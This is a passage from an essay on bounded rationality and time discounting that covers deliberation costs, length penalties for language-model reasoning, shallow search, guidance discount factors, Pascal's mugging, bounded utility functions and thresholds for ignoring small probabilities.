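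Charging the agent for a cost that its goal already includes also does harm, as discounting twice for the same risk did. If the traveller pays the fare and also has a built-in charge of 50p a minute, the three plans seem to be worth £9, £8 and −£4, so the traveller thinks for 1 minute and ends up £1 worse off. In Halpern and Pass's mathematics, the charge can change with circumstances, since complexity can depend on the state of the world. The mathematics leaves open whether the charge estimates some other cost or is something the agent cares about in itself.

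### Deciding how to decide

An agent that weighs the cost of thinking faces the regress that critics raised against utilitarianism, because deciding how long to think also takes thought. In *On the regress problem of deciding how to decide*, Lin observes that people do stop at some point in daily life, and that the problem is to explain why stopping there is rational. Bales's reply to the critics helps a little, since stopping can be right even if nobody has worked out that it is. But an agent's designer still needs to know when the agent should stop.

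The statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1971 that a rational agent should maximise expected utility after subtracting the costs of deliberation. Russell and Subramanian found this hard to apply to single decisions, because working out the best way to deliberate about a chess move may be harder than finding the move. They thought the difficulty disappears only if the designer chooses a whole program in advance. The program may include steps for deciding how long to think, but those steps take time on the machine like any others, so the program's value, V, already reflects that time.

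The designer still has to find the program. Because that work happens once and can improve millions of decisions, it is easier to justify than a fresh calculation each time. Russell and Subramanian give efficient methods for finding the best sequence for the three-rule agent and the mail sorter, but they have none for chess. In such cases, the designer still faces the regress that the agent has been spared.

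They also offer a less demanding approach for an agent that doesn't know its deadline. The agent runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, then 4, 8 and so on, and keeps the latest answer. If the deadline turns out to be t seconds, the first program in the series designed for at least that long has a limit of less than 2t. The runs up to and including that one take less than twice its limit in total, or less than 4t. A machine four times as fast would therefore finish them before the deadline, with an answer roughly as good as the original machine could have produced had it known t from the start.

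This answer is attractive because the agent is slower only by a fixed factor and never has to decide how long to think. But something has to interrupt the agent. If delay steadily reduces the value of an answer and no deadline ever arrives, the designer must tell the agent how good an answer has to be before it stops.

Halpern and Pass set the regress aside by not charging players for working out which program is best. They say this suits players with enough experience to know already. Their approach depends heavily on that assumption. If someone could choose a program after seeing the number, the best choice for a prime would be a program that just prints "prime". It would be correct and incur no charge, because all the computation went into choosing it.

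Lipman (1991) addresses the regress in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*. In his example, one action pays $100 and the other pays nothing if a certain 500-digit number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent knows this rule but not whether the number is prime, so it is uncertain what the second action pays. That uncertainty creates new options, such as trying to compute whether the number is prime. The agent may be unsure whether its calculator can do this, which creates further options, such as buying a book of algorithms.

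Lipman proved that this process always leads to a set of options so complete that including every way to resolve the agent's doubts about them adds nothing new. Reaching that set may require continuing past every finite stage. The economist, not the agent, goes through these stages to describe the agent's situation. Once the description is complete, the agent takes the option that seems best to it.

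So a model of agents choosing the best way to decide need not contradict itself, and Savage's paradox does not arise. But what seems best to Lipman's agent may rest on wildly mistaken beliefs. That is acceptable in a theory meant to predict behaviour, but much less helpful to a designer who wants good behaviour. Thorstad (2022), in *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality*, adds that the chain of problems resembles what a limited agent faces less and less as it grows. Each extra level takes more thought and soon brings little benefit.

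Thorstad also objects to calling an act rational whenever it comes from a rational way of deciding. A bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many intelligent people say the ball costs 10 cents, though it costs 5. They may well have a sensible policy about when to double-check their first thoughts, since checking everything would take too long, and any policy like this will miss some errors. Thorstad thinks the policy can be rational while the answer is not, and that a theory should allow for both judgments.

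### Charging language models by the token

Developers of language models face the same choice. A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many models write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and every token takes time and electricity. A developer who trains a model by reinforcement learning can subtract a penalty for length from its reward, or leave the reward alone and limit the number of tokens when the model runs.

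A made-up case shows how much the details of the penalty matter. Suppose a model can reason for either 2,000 or 10,000 tokens. On easy problems, it is right 95% of the time with 2,000 tokens and 96% with 10,000. On hard problems, the figures are 30% and 60%. Nine in ten problems are easy, and a right answer earns a reward of 1. Training teaches the model to use whichever length earns more on each kind of problem.

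| Penalty | Easy: short, long | Hard: short, long | Average accuracy | Average tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95, 0.96 | 0.30, 0.60 | 92.4% | 10,000 |
| 0.05 per 1,000 tokens | 0.85, 0.46 | 0.20, 0.10 | 88.5% | 2,000 |
| 0.02 per 1,000 tokens | 0.91, 0.76 | 0.26, 0.40 | 91.5% | 2,800 |
| 0.05 per 1,000 tokens, right answers only | 0.855, 0.48 | 0.27, 0.30 | 91.5% | 2,800 |

When the higher penalty applies to every answer, the model uses a fifth as many tokens and its accuracy falls by about four percentage points overall, but by half on hard problems. The lower penalty saves nearly as many tokens without this drop on hard problems. So does the higher penalty if it applies only to right answers, because a wrong answer then earns zero however long it is, so a long attempt at a hard problem is less risky.

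A limit of 4,000 tokens at run time has a different drawback. A model that has learned only the long method will stop partway through its reasoning, like the chess program that loses on time, and may have no answer. One that allows for the limit can use the short method and still get 30% of the hard problems right, and it can return to the long method as soon as the limit is raised to 10,000. A model that has learned short answers from a penalty may keep giving them after saving tokens matters less, until someone retrains it.

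*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) offers a useful way to compare such models. It defines a system's "grasp" as the performance the system can reach with each amount of work, given fixed outside information. Giving a trained model more tokens moves it along this curve of performance against work, while further training can change the curve. One system's grasp dominates another's if the first can reach every level of performance the second can, using no more work.

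A penalised model may give shorter answers because it has learned a more efficient method, or because it simply stops sooner, which the original model could also have done under a token limit. As an example of the first, Sunehag reports that a network trained on the results of a chess engine's searches played strongly without searching. To tell which has happened, a developer would have to test both models at the same range of token limits and report results on hard problems separately.

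The developer would also have to count all the computation the system uses. Many systems run a model inside a program that requests several answers and checks them. Five short attempts at a hard problem use as many tokens as one long attempt. If the attempts are independent and the program can recognise a right answer, the five short attempts together succeed 83% of the time, compared with 60% for the long one. A penalty on the length of each answer would not account for the number of answers.

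No single penalty per token suits every problem. Sunehag cites OpenAI's report from September 2026 that roughly 10,000 agents had produced a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow, using about 130 billion output tokens over 88 hours. Even at the lower rate in the table, the total penalty would be 2.6 million times the reward for a right answer. To get such work from a penalised model, a developer would have to raise the reward or lower the penalty for more important problems.

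None of this shows whether a penalised model prefers to think less. The penalty is part of the reward used to adjust the network during training, and the finished model usually isn't penalised for the tokens it uses. Its short answers may come from habit, from an estimate that more reasoning wouldn't help, or from a better method, and we can't distinguish these causes from a preference for brevity by looking at length alone.

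## Whether limited foresight amounts to discounting

A chess program that plays for quick gains is as hard to interpret as a language model that gives short answers. Tyler noticed that programs with little computing power accept sacrifices that lead to their defeat. Suppose the opponent offers a queen, and taking it leads to checkmate five moves later. A program that searches three moves ahead and then counts pieces calculates that it will be a queen ahead, so it takes the queen. A program that searches deeply enough finds the mate and declines. Tyler concluded that limited resources make an agent act as if it valued short-term gains over long-term results, and he counted this as a kind of discounting.

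Perplexed thought chess was the wrong example, because a win is worth the same after 5 moves or 50. Tyler replied that chess programs do rank a mate in 20 moves above a mate in 100. A program that can force mate in ten moves can often make an idle move and still force mate afterwards, so if all wins count equally, it may idle until the opponent can claim a draw. A small bonus for faster wins prevents this, but it only helps the program choose between wins and doesn't explain why the program took the queen.

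Discounting can't explain that either. Let a win be worth 1 and a loss −1, with a discount factor of 0.8 per move. For a program that searches the whole game, taking the queen and losing on move 5 is worth −0.8^5, or about −0.33. Declining it and winning on move 40 is worth 0.8^40, or about 0.0001, so the program declines. A discount factor shrinks wins and losses without changing their signs, so it can't make a loss look better than a win. The short-sighted program takes the queen because it stops searching too early and relies on a bad estimate.

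Perplexed's other objection was that an evaluation function should estimate the value of everything still to come, including the part the agent hasn't worked out. Someone who judged a lifetime by its next few years wouldn't put up with school for the sake of a higher income later. Perplexed mentioned A*, a standard route-finding algorithm, whose estimates are meant to be optimistic. If one branch could yield 8 at most and another already guarantees 10, an agent can safely drop the first. This kind of pruning doesn't favour the near future.

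Tyler replied that it would take "a major miracle" to find an evaluation function that took every later branch into account and still ran fast enough. Better estimates need more computation, which the agent lacks. Chess programs take precautions, such as not stopping their search in the middle of an exchange of pieces, but their estimates can still be poor.

However, poor estimates can err in either direction, and limited computation resembles discounting only when the errors make later benefits look too small. A piece count makes this kind of error when it undervalues an attack that will succeed in ten moves. But an evaluation function that overrated attacks would make a program give up pieces for attacks that failed, and an observer might well say that the program cared too much about the long run. Tyler was right about how weak programs often behave, and Perplexed about the purpose of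 their estimates.

### What to put where the search stops

Perplexed also said that an agent short of computing power should make its calculations less accurate instead of cutting them off. Tyler thought it would have to do both, since a machine with a million cycles a second can't look 150 moves ahead in go. But some programs now do roughly what Perplexed suggested. Monte Carlo tree search evaluates a position by playing many simulated games from it, choosing the moves partly at random, and averaging the results. If White wins 550 of 1,000 games, draws 250 and loses 200, the position is worth 0.35 to White on a scale from −1 to 1.

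This estimate covers the whole remaining game, even though the program has examined very few of the possible continuations. It is imperfect, because another thousand games would probably give a figure a few hundredths higher or lower, and partly random moves may seldom produce the one sequence that wins a difficult position.

Hammond's *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2025) gives a general theory of such estimates. An agent that can't analyse a whole decision tree cuts off some of its branches. At each cut it puts its own estimate of the expected utility that a full analysis of the missing branch would have given. It then works backwards from the ends of the tree, averaging the values where chance decides and taking the highest where the agent does.

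Suppose an agent can take a certain 10 or a gamble. Half the time the gamble pays 4 and ends, and half the time it leads to a cut. If the agent estimates the value beyond the cut at 20, the gamble is worth 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 20 = 12, so the agent should take it. If it puts a zero at the cut, the gamble is worth 2. Hammond argues that the usual case for maximising expected utility extends to trees like this one. His argument supports Perplexed's account of what the number at a cut means, but it doesn't make the number accurate. An agent that put a zero at every cut could still be consistent, but it would be as short-sighted as Tyler's chess programs.

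Designers of robots and other controllers use the same idea. The planner in *Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) adds the rewards from the first few steps of a plan to a learned estimate of the long-term value of the position near the plan's end. In one simulated task, a planner that looked five steps ahead improved more slowly than one that looked nine steps ahead, but eventually performed equally well because the estimate made up for most of what the shorter search missed.

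Hammond's trees also allow for events that the agent can't yet describe. In Homer's story of the Sirens, unwary sailors thought they were choosing between a short route past an island and a long detour. They didn't know that singing on the island would lure them to their deaths. Circe told Odysseus about the singing and about a remedy the sailors had never considered, which was to block his crew's ears with wax and have himself tied to the mast.

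An unpredictable future is a reason to give later benefits less weight only if surprises tend to make things worse. Suppose a branch is worth 30 if all goes as expected, and there is a 10% chance of a surprise. If a surprise would leave the agent with nothing, the branch is worth 27. If the agent expects to do equally well after a surprise, the branch is still worth 30, and if it expects to get 50, the branch is worth 32.

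Limited foresight doesn't always affect the distant future most, either. In 2006 the world chess champion, Vladimir Kramnik, made a queen move that let the program Deep Fritz mate him on the next move. He had been planning the queen move for five moves and had recalculated it many times. Hammond suggests that he had become fixed on an earlier picture of the game. If his king had been on the next square, he could have answered the check. A discounter would have given the most weight to the next move, but Kramnik missed it while looking far ahead.

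### Cut-offs, risk and noise

When limited foresight does reduce the weight of later benefits, how the weight changes with delay depends on the cause. For example, a search that stops after 20 steps and assigns no value to anything later still gives full weight to every benefit up to step 20.

Under a constant risk of death, the expected value of a benefit falls smoothly with its delay. If p is the chance of dying at each step, the agent survives t steps with probability (1 − p)^t. A benefit t steps away that is worth u to a living agent and nothing to a dead one therefore has an expected value of (1 − p)^t × u. This is exponential discounting with a factor of 1 − p. Mintz-Woo (2019), in *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk*, defends a positive discount rate on similar grounds, as an allowance for outcomes that a planner's model leaves out. He expects the justified rate to be lower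 in most cases than the rates economists infer from behaviour.

The curve is exponential only if the agent knows the risk. Suppose it thinks the risk is equally likely to be 1% or 20% a step. The weight then falls by 10.5% over the first step but by only 1% between steps 50 and 51, because an agent that survives for 50 steps almost certainly faces the lower risk.

Noisy forecasts produce yet another discount curve. Perplexed asked Tyler for a worked example of uncertainty acting like discounting, but Tyler described tree-pruning instead and admitted that this wasn't mathematics. *Myopia and Discounting* (Gabaix and Laibson, 2017) provides the mathematics. Its model agent is perfectly patient, so it values a benefit equally whenever it comes. But the agent has to estimate how good each future benefit will be, and its estimates are less reliable for later benefits.

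Suppose benefits of a certain kind have an average value of m, with variance V (a measure of how widely they vary). The agent imagines one that is t steps away and arrives at a figure s, which is the true value u plus a random error. The error averages zero, and its variance is Nt, so it grows in proportion to the delay. If both the values and the errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate is an average of s and m in which each counts in inverse proportion to its variance:

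estimate = (s/(Nt) + m/V) / (1/(Nt) + 1/V)

Multiplying the top and bottom by Nt, and writing a for N/V, gives:

estimate = (s + atm) / (1 + at) = m + (s − m)/(1 + at)

If m is zero, the estimate is s/(1 + at). The errors cancel out over many forecasts, so the average estimate for a benefit of true value u is u/(1 + at). On average, the agent behaves as if it multiplied later benefits by 1/(1 + at), which is a hyperbolic discount function. The weight falls because the agent sensibly relies less on its imagination, and more on the average, as the delay grows. The random errors alone wouldn't cause this, since they are as likely to be too high as too low.

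The table compares this curve, for a = 0.1, with the other two. The risk of death is one in eleven at each step, so after one step it gives the same weight as the noisy forecasts.

| Cause | Weight at 1 step | At 10 steps | At 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search that stops after 20 steps, with zero beyond | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| One-in-eleven risk of death at each step | 0.909 | 0.386 | 0.00007 |
| Noisy forecasts | 0.909 | 0.5 | 0.091 |

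The noisy forecaster gives a benefit 100 steps away more than a thousand times as much weight as the agent at risk of death does. An agent with noisy forecasts would have an exponential curve only if the variance of its errors grew exponentially. For a discount factor of 0.8, the variance would have to be about 8 times V at ten steps and about 70,000 times V at fifty. Gabaix and Laibson call such assumptions heroic. So Perplexed was right to doubt that uncertainty in general has the same effect as a risk of death.

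The resemblance to discounting also depends on the average being near zero. Suppose benefits of a certain kind average 1 and a is still 0.1. From ten steps away, a benefit actually worth 3 looks like 2 on average, much as it would under discounting. But a benefit worth 0.5 looks like 0.75, so it seems better when it is further off. An event worth −1 looks like 0 from ten steps away and like 0.82 from a hundred, and no discount factor can make something bad look good.

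People and animals seem more patient when they understand the future better. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment in which monkeys discounted rewards by about 10% a second in an abstract task on a screen, but hardly at all when the task resembled foraging. In another, people more patiently divided their work between now and later if they had an hour to think first. Measured discount rates also correlate only weakly across different areas of a person's life, which would be odd if everyone had one general level of patience.

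This is good evidence that forecasting explains part of what looks like impatience, but it doesn't show that forecasting explains all of it. Gabaix and Laibson accept that genuine time preference can also exist. They also prove that a researcher who wrongly assumed that their agent discounted, and inferred its discount function from its choices, would get exactly the curve that noisy forecasting produces.

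### The same curve as a forecast and as a goal

A designer might therefore think it makes no difference whether to write 1/(1 + at) into an agent's goal or leave the agent to correct its own forecasts. It makes a large difference once time passes. Suppose an agent can have a benefit of 10 at step 20 or a benefit of 15 at step 30, and its goal contains the curve with a = 0.1:

| Viewed from | Value of 10 at step 20 | Value of 15 at step 30 | Preference |
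|---|---|---|---|
| Step 0 | 3.33 | 3.75 | Wait for the 15 |
| Step 10 | 5 | 5 | Indifferent |
| Step 20 | 10 | 7.5 | Take the 10 |

At step 0 the agent plans to wait, but it knows that it will change its mind. It would give up as much as 0.42 to prevent this, and at step 15 it would give up something to undo whatever it had arranged. Yudkowsky had warned about this sort of waste. One commenter replied that the two selves can avoid it by bargaining, as two people with different goals might, or by making a commitment that a third party enforces.

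This reply helps, but a bargain isn't always available. In the example, the agent at step 20 would want at least 2.5 extra to wait. If the agent at step 0 set that amount aside, it would give up 2.5 now for something it values at only a third as much. It would lose 1.67 to secure a gain of 0.42. A binding commitment would be worth making if it cost less than 0.42. Otherwise the agent at step 0 does best to keep its money and accept that it will later take the 10.

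Now suppose the agent is patient and the curve comes from noisy forecasts. It doesn't know that the benefits' true values are 10 and 15. On average, its estimates match the values in the table, so it will often prefer the later benefit at step 0 and take the earlier one at step 20. The agent can't predict this switch, though an observer who knew the true values could. If it estimates the later benefit at 3.75 now, 3.75 is also its best guess of what its estimate will be at step 20. It has no reason to bind itself, because by step 20 it will have better information and the same goal.

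The correction is harmless in this sense, although the agent's ignorance still leaves it with 10 instead of 15. Trusting its raw forecasts would be worse on the whole, since the correction halves the average squared error at ten steps with a = 0.1. With better foresight, this agent would wait for the 15, whereas an agent with the curve in its goal takes the 10 even when it can see the 15 clearly.

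An agent that is unsure of its risk of death has a flattening curve too, but it sticks to its plans if all it learns is that it is still alive. At the start, it gives step 51 about 1% less weight than step 50. By step 50, it has learned that its risk is almost certainly 1%, so it still gives step 51 about 1% less weight.

Gabaix and Laibson point out that people seldom pay for commitments in real markets, and that most experiments find only weak demand for them. This evidence fits their theory, but it is also what we would expect if people discounted hyperbolically without foreseeing that they would change their minds, so it can't show which explanation is right.

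### Planning with a smaller discount factor than the true one

An agent can correct each forecast separately only if it knows how noisy each one is. A cruder method is to plan with a single discount factor smaller than the one in its goal. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) distinguishes the evaluation discount factor, which is used to judge the agent, from the guidance discount factor, which the agent uses to plan. Designers had long used a smaller guidance factor to save computation and had expected worse decisions as a result. Jiang and colleagues showed that it can lead to better decisions, even for an agent with unlimited computing power, if the agent has learned its model of the world from limited data.

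The reason is overfitting, which means mistaking accidents in the data for real patterns. Consider a problem with ten situations and two possible actions in each, which gives 1,024 policies. Suppose the agent knows the immediate rewards but has to learn from data where each action leads. With a guidance factor of zero, it takes the action with the highest immediate reward in each situation, so, barring ties, it chooses the same policy whatever the data. With a factor close to 1, at least 256 policies could appear best, depending on the data, and a few unlucky observations can lead the agent to choose a bad one.

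Jiang and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent's loss compared with the best policy is at most the sum of two terms. The first is the loss from short-sightedness, which shrinks to zero as the guidance factor rises to the true factor. The second is the loss from errors in the model. It shrinks as the agent gets more data but grows with the guidance factor, because errors build up over more steps and more policies could be optimal. The sum is usually smallest at a guidance factor between zero and the true factor, and more data moves that point closer to the true factor.

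The bound shows the direction of the effect but gives little information about its size. With a true factor of 0.99 and a guidance factor of 0.5, the first amount alone is 98 times the largest possible reward per step, and the most any agent could earn in total is 100 times that reward. The evidence that the effect matters comes from the experiments.

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems with ten situations, two actions and a true discount factor of 0.99. For each problem, they made 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They built a model from each dataset, found the best policy for the model at guidance factors from 0 to 0.99, and scored each policy in the real problem with the true factor. The best guidance factor averaged between 0.4 and 0.65 and rose with the amount of data. Factors in that range correspond to planning two or three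 steps ahead, compared with about 100 for the true factor.

Such short planning probably works so well here because each action leads at random to one of five situations, so early choices soon stop mattering. In the example of 10 at step 1 or 30 at step 6, an agent with a guidance factor of 0.6 would value the 30 at about 2.3 and wrongly choose the 10. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari examine which features of a problem limit the harm from planning too few steps ahead when the model is accurate. They find that some depend on the rewards and others on how actions lead from one situation to another.

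A deeper search can also be worse when the model is correct but the agent can sample only some of the possible futures. Jiang and colleagues tested the search method UCT on a standard task with 5,000, 20,000 and 100,000 simulated runs. A medium search depth earned the most reward each time, and the best depth increased with the number of runs. These programs did better by looking less far ahead than they could have, whereas Tyler had assumed that weak programs look only a short way ahead because they lack the computation to look further.

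These results don't justify putting the smaller factor in the goal. When Jiang and colleagues compared fixed guidance factors of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.99, none was best for every amount of data. They also let the agent choose its own factor by cross-validation, building a model from part of the data and testing the resulting policies on the rest. This did nearly as well as the best fixed factor at every amount of data. But the agent needed the true factor of 0.99 as the standard for these tests. If it had judged the policies by the smaller factor, it would have had no reason to plan further ahead as its model improved.

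Later work adjusts the planning horizon to what the agent knows. *POMRL* (2022) reports that the best horizon is longer when the agent has more data or gives more weight to accurate prior knowledge. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) sets a separate horizon for each situation, based on how quickly the model's errors build up around it. Agents using this method learned more efficiently than agents using the standard methods tested. A robot using it could plan far ahead in an empty corridor, where its predictions are reliable, but only a few steps ahead in a crowd.

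## Whether small probabilities may be ignored, and by what rule

An agent may also prune a branch because it is unlikely, even if it is near. A driver saves effort and loses almost nothing by not planning for a meteorite hitting the road ahead. This shortcut is much harder to judge when the unlikely branch would have enormous consequences, as it did for the AI that would gamble everything on a tiny chance of time travel.

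The best-known case is Pascal's mugging, which grew out of informal discussions among Yudkowsky and others. In the version in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value* (Kosonen 2022), a stranger asks a passer-by for a small amount of money and promises in return to use magic to provide a thousand quadrillion (10^18) happy days in the Seventh Dimension. The name comes from Pascal's wager, the argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward in heaven makes it wise to believe in God, though the mugger promises only a finite reward.

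Suppose the money is worth 10 happy days to the passer-by, who thinks there is a one-in-10^15 chance that the stranger is telling the truth. A promise of 10^18 days is then worth 10^18 × 10^−15 = 1,000 days, so the passer-by should pay. If the chance is one in 10^20, the offer is worth only 0.01 days, but the stranger can raise its value to 10 billion days by promising 10^30. Unless the probability falls at least as fast as the promise grows, some promise will be large enough to make paying worthwhile.

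Almost everyone thinks the passer-by should keep the money, but it is hard to find a rule that gives this answer without giving bad answers in other cases.

### An expected utility that never settles

In Pascal's mugging, an agent that maximizes expected utility would pay the mugger, though few people would. Peter de Blanc (2007) proved in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* that for some agents expected utility does not converge, so they cannot use it to choose between actions.

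De Blanc's agent faces an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. It has tried a few inputs and wants to know the expected utility of a new one. It gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results so far. These probabilities can't shrink too fast, because a program must be able to calculate a minimum for each of them. The agent's utility has no limit, and a program can find outputs whose utility exceeds any chosen number.

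Expected utility can fail to converge because short programs can describe gigantic numbers. Suppose each extra character in a program divides its probability by 100. The number 9^9 is about 387 million. Adding two characters gives 9^9^9, which has about 370 million digits, but lowers the probability only by a factor of 10,000. For any formula a computer could calculate from n, the largest number that any of the first n programs can produce exceeds the formula's value for infinitely many values of n. So there are infinitely many hypotheses whose utility multiplied by their probability is at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms does not converge.

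*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (De Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and compare whole policies. If such an agent's utility has no upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined, including the policy of never paying muggers. This problem arises even if no mugger approaches the agent, because its own hypotheses already include possibilities as extreme as a mugger's claims.

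The proof assumes an agent that considers a very wide range of hypotheses. In a LessWrong discussion, *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, one participant tried to avoid the result by choosing which possible worlds the agent would consider. Another replied that the theorem doesn't allow this, since the agent must give some probability to every computable function that fits the data. A designer could still build an agent that considers fewer hypotheses, which de Blanc lists as a way to avoid the result. He also questions his own assumption that utility depends only on what the agent perceives, which is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families rather than the families themselves. The proof doesn't work without that assumption, but dropping it doesn't guarantee that the expected utilities are finite. He thought the simplest approach might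 be a bounded utility function, one that stays between fixed upper and lower limits.

Changing the agent's probabilities looks like an easier answer to the mugger. Robin Hanson suggested that few people can have power over everyone else's existence, so a claim to affect a huge number of people should get a correspondingly tiny probability. If the probability halves whenever the promise doubles, the mugger gains nothing by promising more. Hanson's argument is a good reason to doubt someone who claims power over that many people, but Kosonen points out that it is weaker when the mugger promises all the happy days to one person. She also objects to assigning a gamble zero probability merely because it causes trouble, since a probability should depend on the evidence.

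### Putting a limit in the goal

A passer-by with a bounded goal refuses to pay the mugger if the bound is low enough. Suppose no outcome can be worth more to the passer-by than a trillion happy days. A one-in-10^15 chance of anything is then worth at most 0.001 days, which is less than the money is worth. With a bound of 10^18 days, the passer-by would still pay. An agent with a bounded goal therefore ignores small enough probabilities without a separate rule, and how small depends on the bound and on what the gamble costs.

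In the comments under "Against Discount Rates", a commenter called Peter, probably de Blanc, said that an AI needed some sort of bounded utility function, though not necessarily one that discounted the future. Yudkowsky called the proposal "a grave sin". He said that nobody whose own utility function was unbounded should build an AI with a bounded one, and that giving up infinite potential for "cheap math" was among the worst mistakes a designer could make. He said designers should find a way to deal with unbounded utilities instead.

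Another commenter asked why Yudkowsky assumed that Peter's utility function, or any human's, was unbounded. The question is fair, because his objection doesn't apply to people whose values really do have a limit. De Blanc's proof also shows that Yudkowsky's demand is hard to meet, since a designer who keeps an unbounded, computable goal has to give up something else, such as the wide range of hypotheses. Kosonen notes that the standard axioms for maximising expected utility require utility to be bounded, so the bound is more than a programmer's trick.

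But a bound on utility can have ugly consequences. Let the utility of N happy lives be 1 − e^(−N/1,000,000,000), which levels off towards 1 as N grows. Suppose a civilisation of 80 billion people faces a one-in-100,000 risk of losing almost everyone, and can remove the risk by killing half its population. The killings would lower utility by about 4 × 10^−18, while removing the risk would raise expected utility by about 10^−5, so an agent with this goal would kill 40 billion people to avoid an expected loss of 800,000.

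One LessWrong commenter raised a case like this, and another replied that the function should level off only near the number of people the universe can hold. That would help, but the designer would have to estimate that number, and an estimate written into a goal goes out of date, as the discount factor of 0.8 did in the earlier example. A higher limit also lets the mugger succeed with smaller probabilities.

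Kosonen describes another problem, in which the agent's choice depends on things it can't affect. Suppose there is a 90% chance that 40 billion happy people have already lived and a 10% chance that almost nobody has. One project will add 10 billion happy lives in the first case, and the other will add one happy life in the second. With the same utility function, the first project is worth about 4 × 10^−18 and the second about 10^−10, so the agent chooses a 10% chance of adding one life over a 90% chance of adding 10 billion.

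A designer might try to leave the value of outcomes unbounded and bound only the utility that the agent uses to compare risks. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes this as an extreme form of risk aversion. This approach lets the designer keep an additive view, on which a population is better whenever its total well-being is greater. But Kosonen shows that an additive view combined with bounded utility can favour prospects that are better for no one and worse for some.

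For example, suppose 1,000 people can either have 10 units of well-being each for certain, or share the outcome of a single coin toss that gives each of them 30 units on heads and nothing on tails. The toss gives each person an expected 15 units, so it is the better prospect for everyone if prospects are judged by expected well-being. If the agent's utility for a total well-being of W is 1 − e^(−W/10,000), the certain total of 10,000 has a utility of 0.63 and the toss has an expected utility of 0.48. The agent therefore picks the certain total, although it gives every person a worse prospect. Someone could defend this choice because it rules out everyone ending up with nothing, but the designer would then need to argue directly for caring about more than each person's prospects.

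### Treating small probabilities as zero

Monton (2019), in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, changes the theory of rational choice and keeps the agent's goal the same. He argues that people should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever the utilities involved, because maximising expected utility can make them almost certain to end up poor or near death for no good reason.

About three centuries ago, Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed ignoring small probabilities to deal with the St Petersburg game, in which a player tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins $2^n if this takes n tosses. There is a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the expected winnings, so the total is infinite. Yet Bernoulli thought no sensible person would pay even 20 coins to play.

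Any threshold makes the total finite, but the total depends heavily on which threshold is used. The naturalist Buffon suggested one in 10,000, roughly the chance that a 56-year-old man would die within a day, which he thought reasonable people ignored. That threshold makes the game worth about $13. Kosonen reports that Monton suggests one in 2 quadrillion, which makes the game worth about $50, and that Monton thinks the right threshold can vary from person to person within reason.

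A threshold can also make a decision depend on how someone describes the possibilities. Suppose a machine has a 1% chance of failing, which would cost its owner 1,000, and the owner can prevent this for 1. The expected loss is 10, so the owner should pay. Then an engineer lists 200 ways the machine can fail, each with a probability of one in 20,000. An owner who uses Buffon's threshold would ignore every one of them and not pay, even though the total chance of failure is still 1%.

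The owner could group outcomes by their utility, which makes the 200 failures a single outcome again if they all cost 1,000. This stops working if the costs differ slightly. Beckstead and Thomas suggest a better rule, tail discounting, which ranks all outcomes by utility and ignores only the extremes at each end. With a threshold of one in 10,000, the owner would ignore the worst 0.01 percentage points of the 1% risk and still expect to lose about 9.9, however finely the engineer divides the failures.

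*Deontological decision theory* (Barrington, 2022) lists some other odd effects of ignoring an outcome completely. Someone who ignores a one-in-20,000 chance of a flood won't care if that chance falls to one in 20 million. They also won't care whether the flood would ruin a carpet or drown a town.

The dominance objection is that a threshold can make an agent indifferent between two options when one is clearly better. Under the simplest rule, a free lottery ticket with a tiny chance of a prize is worth the same as no ticket. Defenders can use the ignored outcomes to break ties, so that the agent takes the free ticket. According to Kosonen, a rule with this tie-breaker still violates the dominance principle in more complicated cases. The tie-breaker also doesn't help when the better option has a trivial drawback. For example, an agent using it with Buffon's threshold wouldn't spend a penny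 on a one-in-20,000 chance of saving a million lives.

Tail discounting avoids these breaches of dominance, but like other threshold rules it is vulnerable to money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have had for free. Suppose an agent with Buffon's threshold holds ticket B, which pays 100 if a one-in-1,000 draw succeeds. Ticket A pays a million if both that draw and a later one-in-100 draw succeed. The agent values B at about 0.1 and A at zero, because it ignores A's one-in-100,000 chance of paying out.

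If the first draw succeeds, someone will offer the agent A in exchange for B. By then A will have a 1% chance of paying a million, so the agent will want to swap. Before the draw, though, it thinks swapping would leave it with a worthless ticket, so it will pay 0.05 to prevent the offer, even though it could keep B for free by refusing.

Kosonen considers resolute choice as one reply. A resolute agent makes a plan at the start and sticks to it, so it would plan to keep B and turn down the swap. This saves the 0.05, but the agent then has to refuse a 1% chance of a million in favour of a certain 100 because of a plan it made while ignoring the million.

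A stronger reply is that agents with unbounded utilities are open to money pumps too. Suppose the St Petersburg game pays in something that never loses its value, such as happy days, and an agent holds a slightly improved version of the game. Whatever finite prize the agent wins, it would pay $100 to swap the prize for a new ordinary game, since the new game has infinite expected value. The agent can foresee this, so it would pay $50 beforehand to keep the improved game and receive no further offers. Money pumps are therefore a reason to worry about thresholds, but not to return to unbounded expected utility.

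Thresholds also cause trouble when many agents use them. Kosonen imagines an asteroid heading for Earth and many separate defence systems, each with a tiny chance of stopping it. If there are 50,000 systems and each independently has a one-in-20,000 chance, firing them all would have about a 92% chance of stopping the asteroid. But if each operator ignores any chance below one in 10,000, nobody fires. The operators could consider their joint chance instead, but each would then need to know what all the others would do, even those on other planets.

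### Skipping branches to save work

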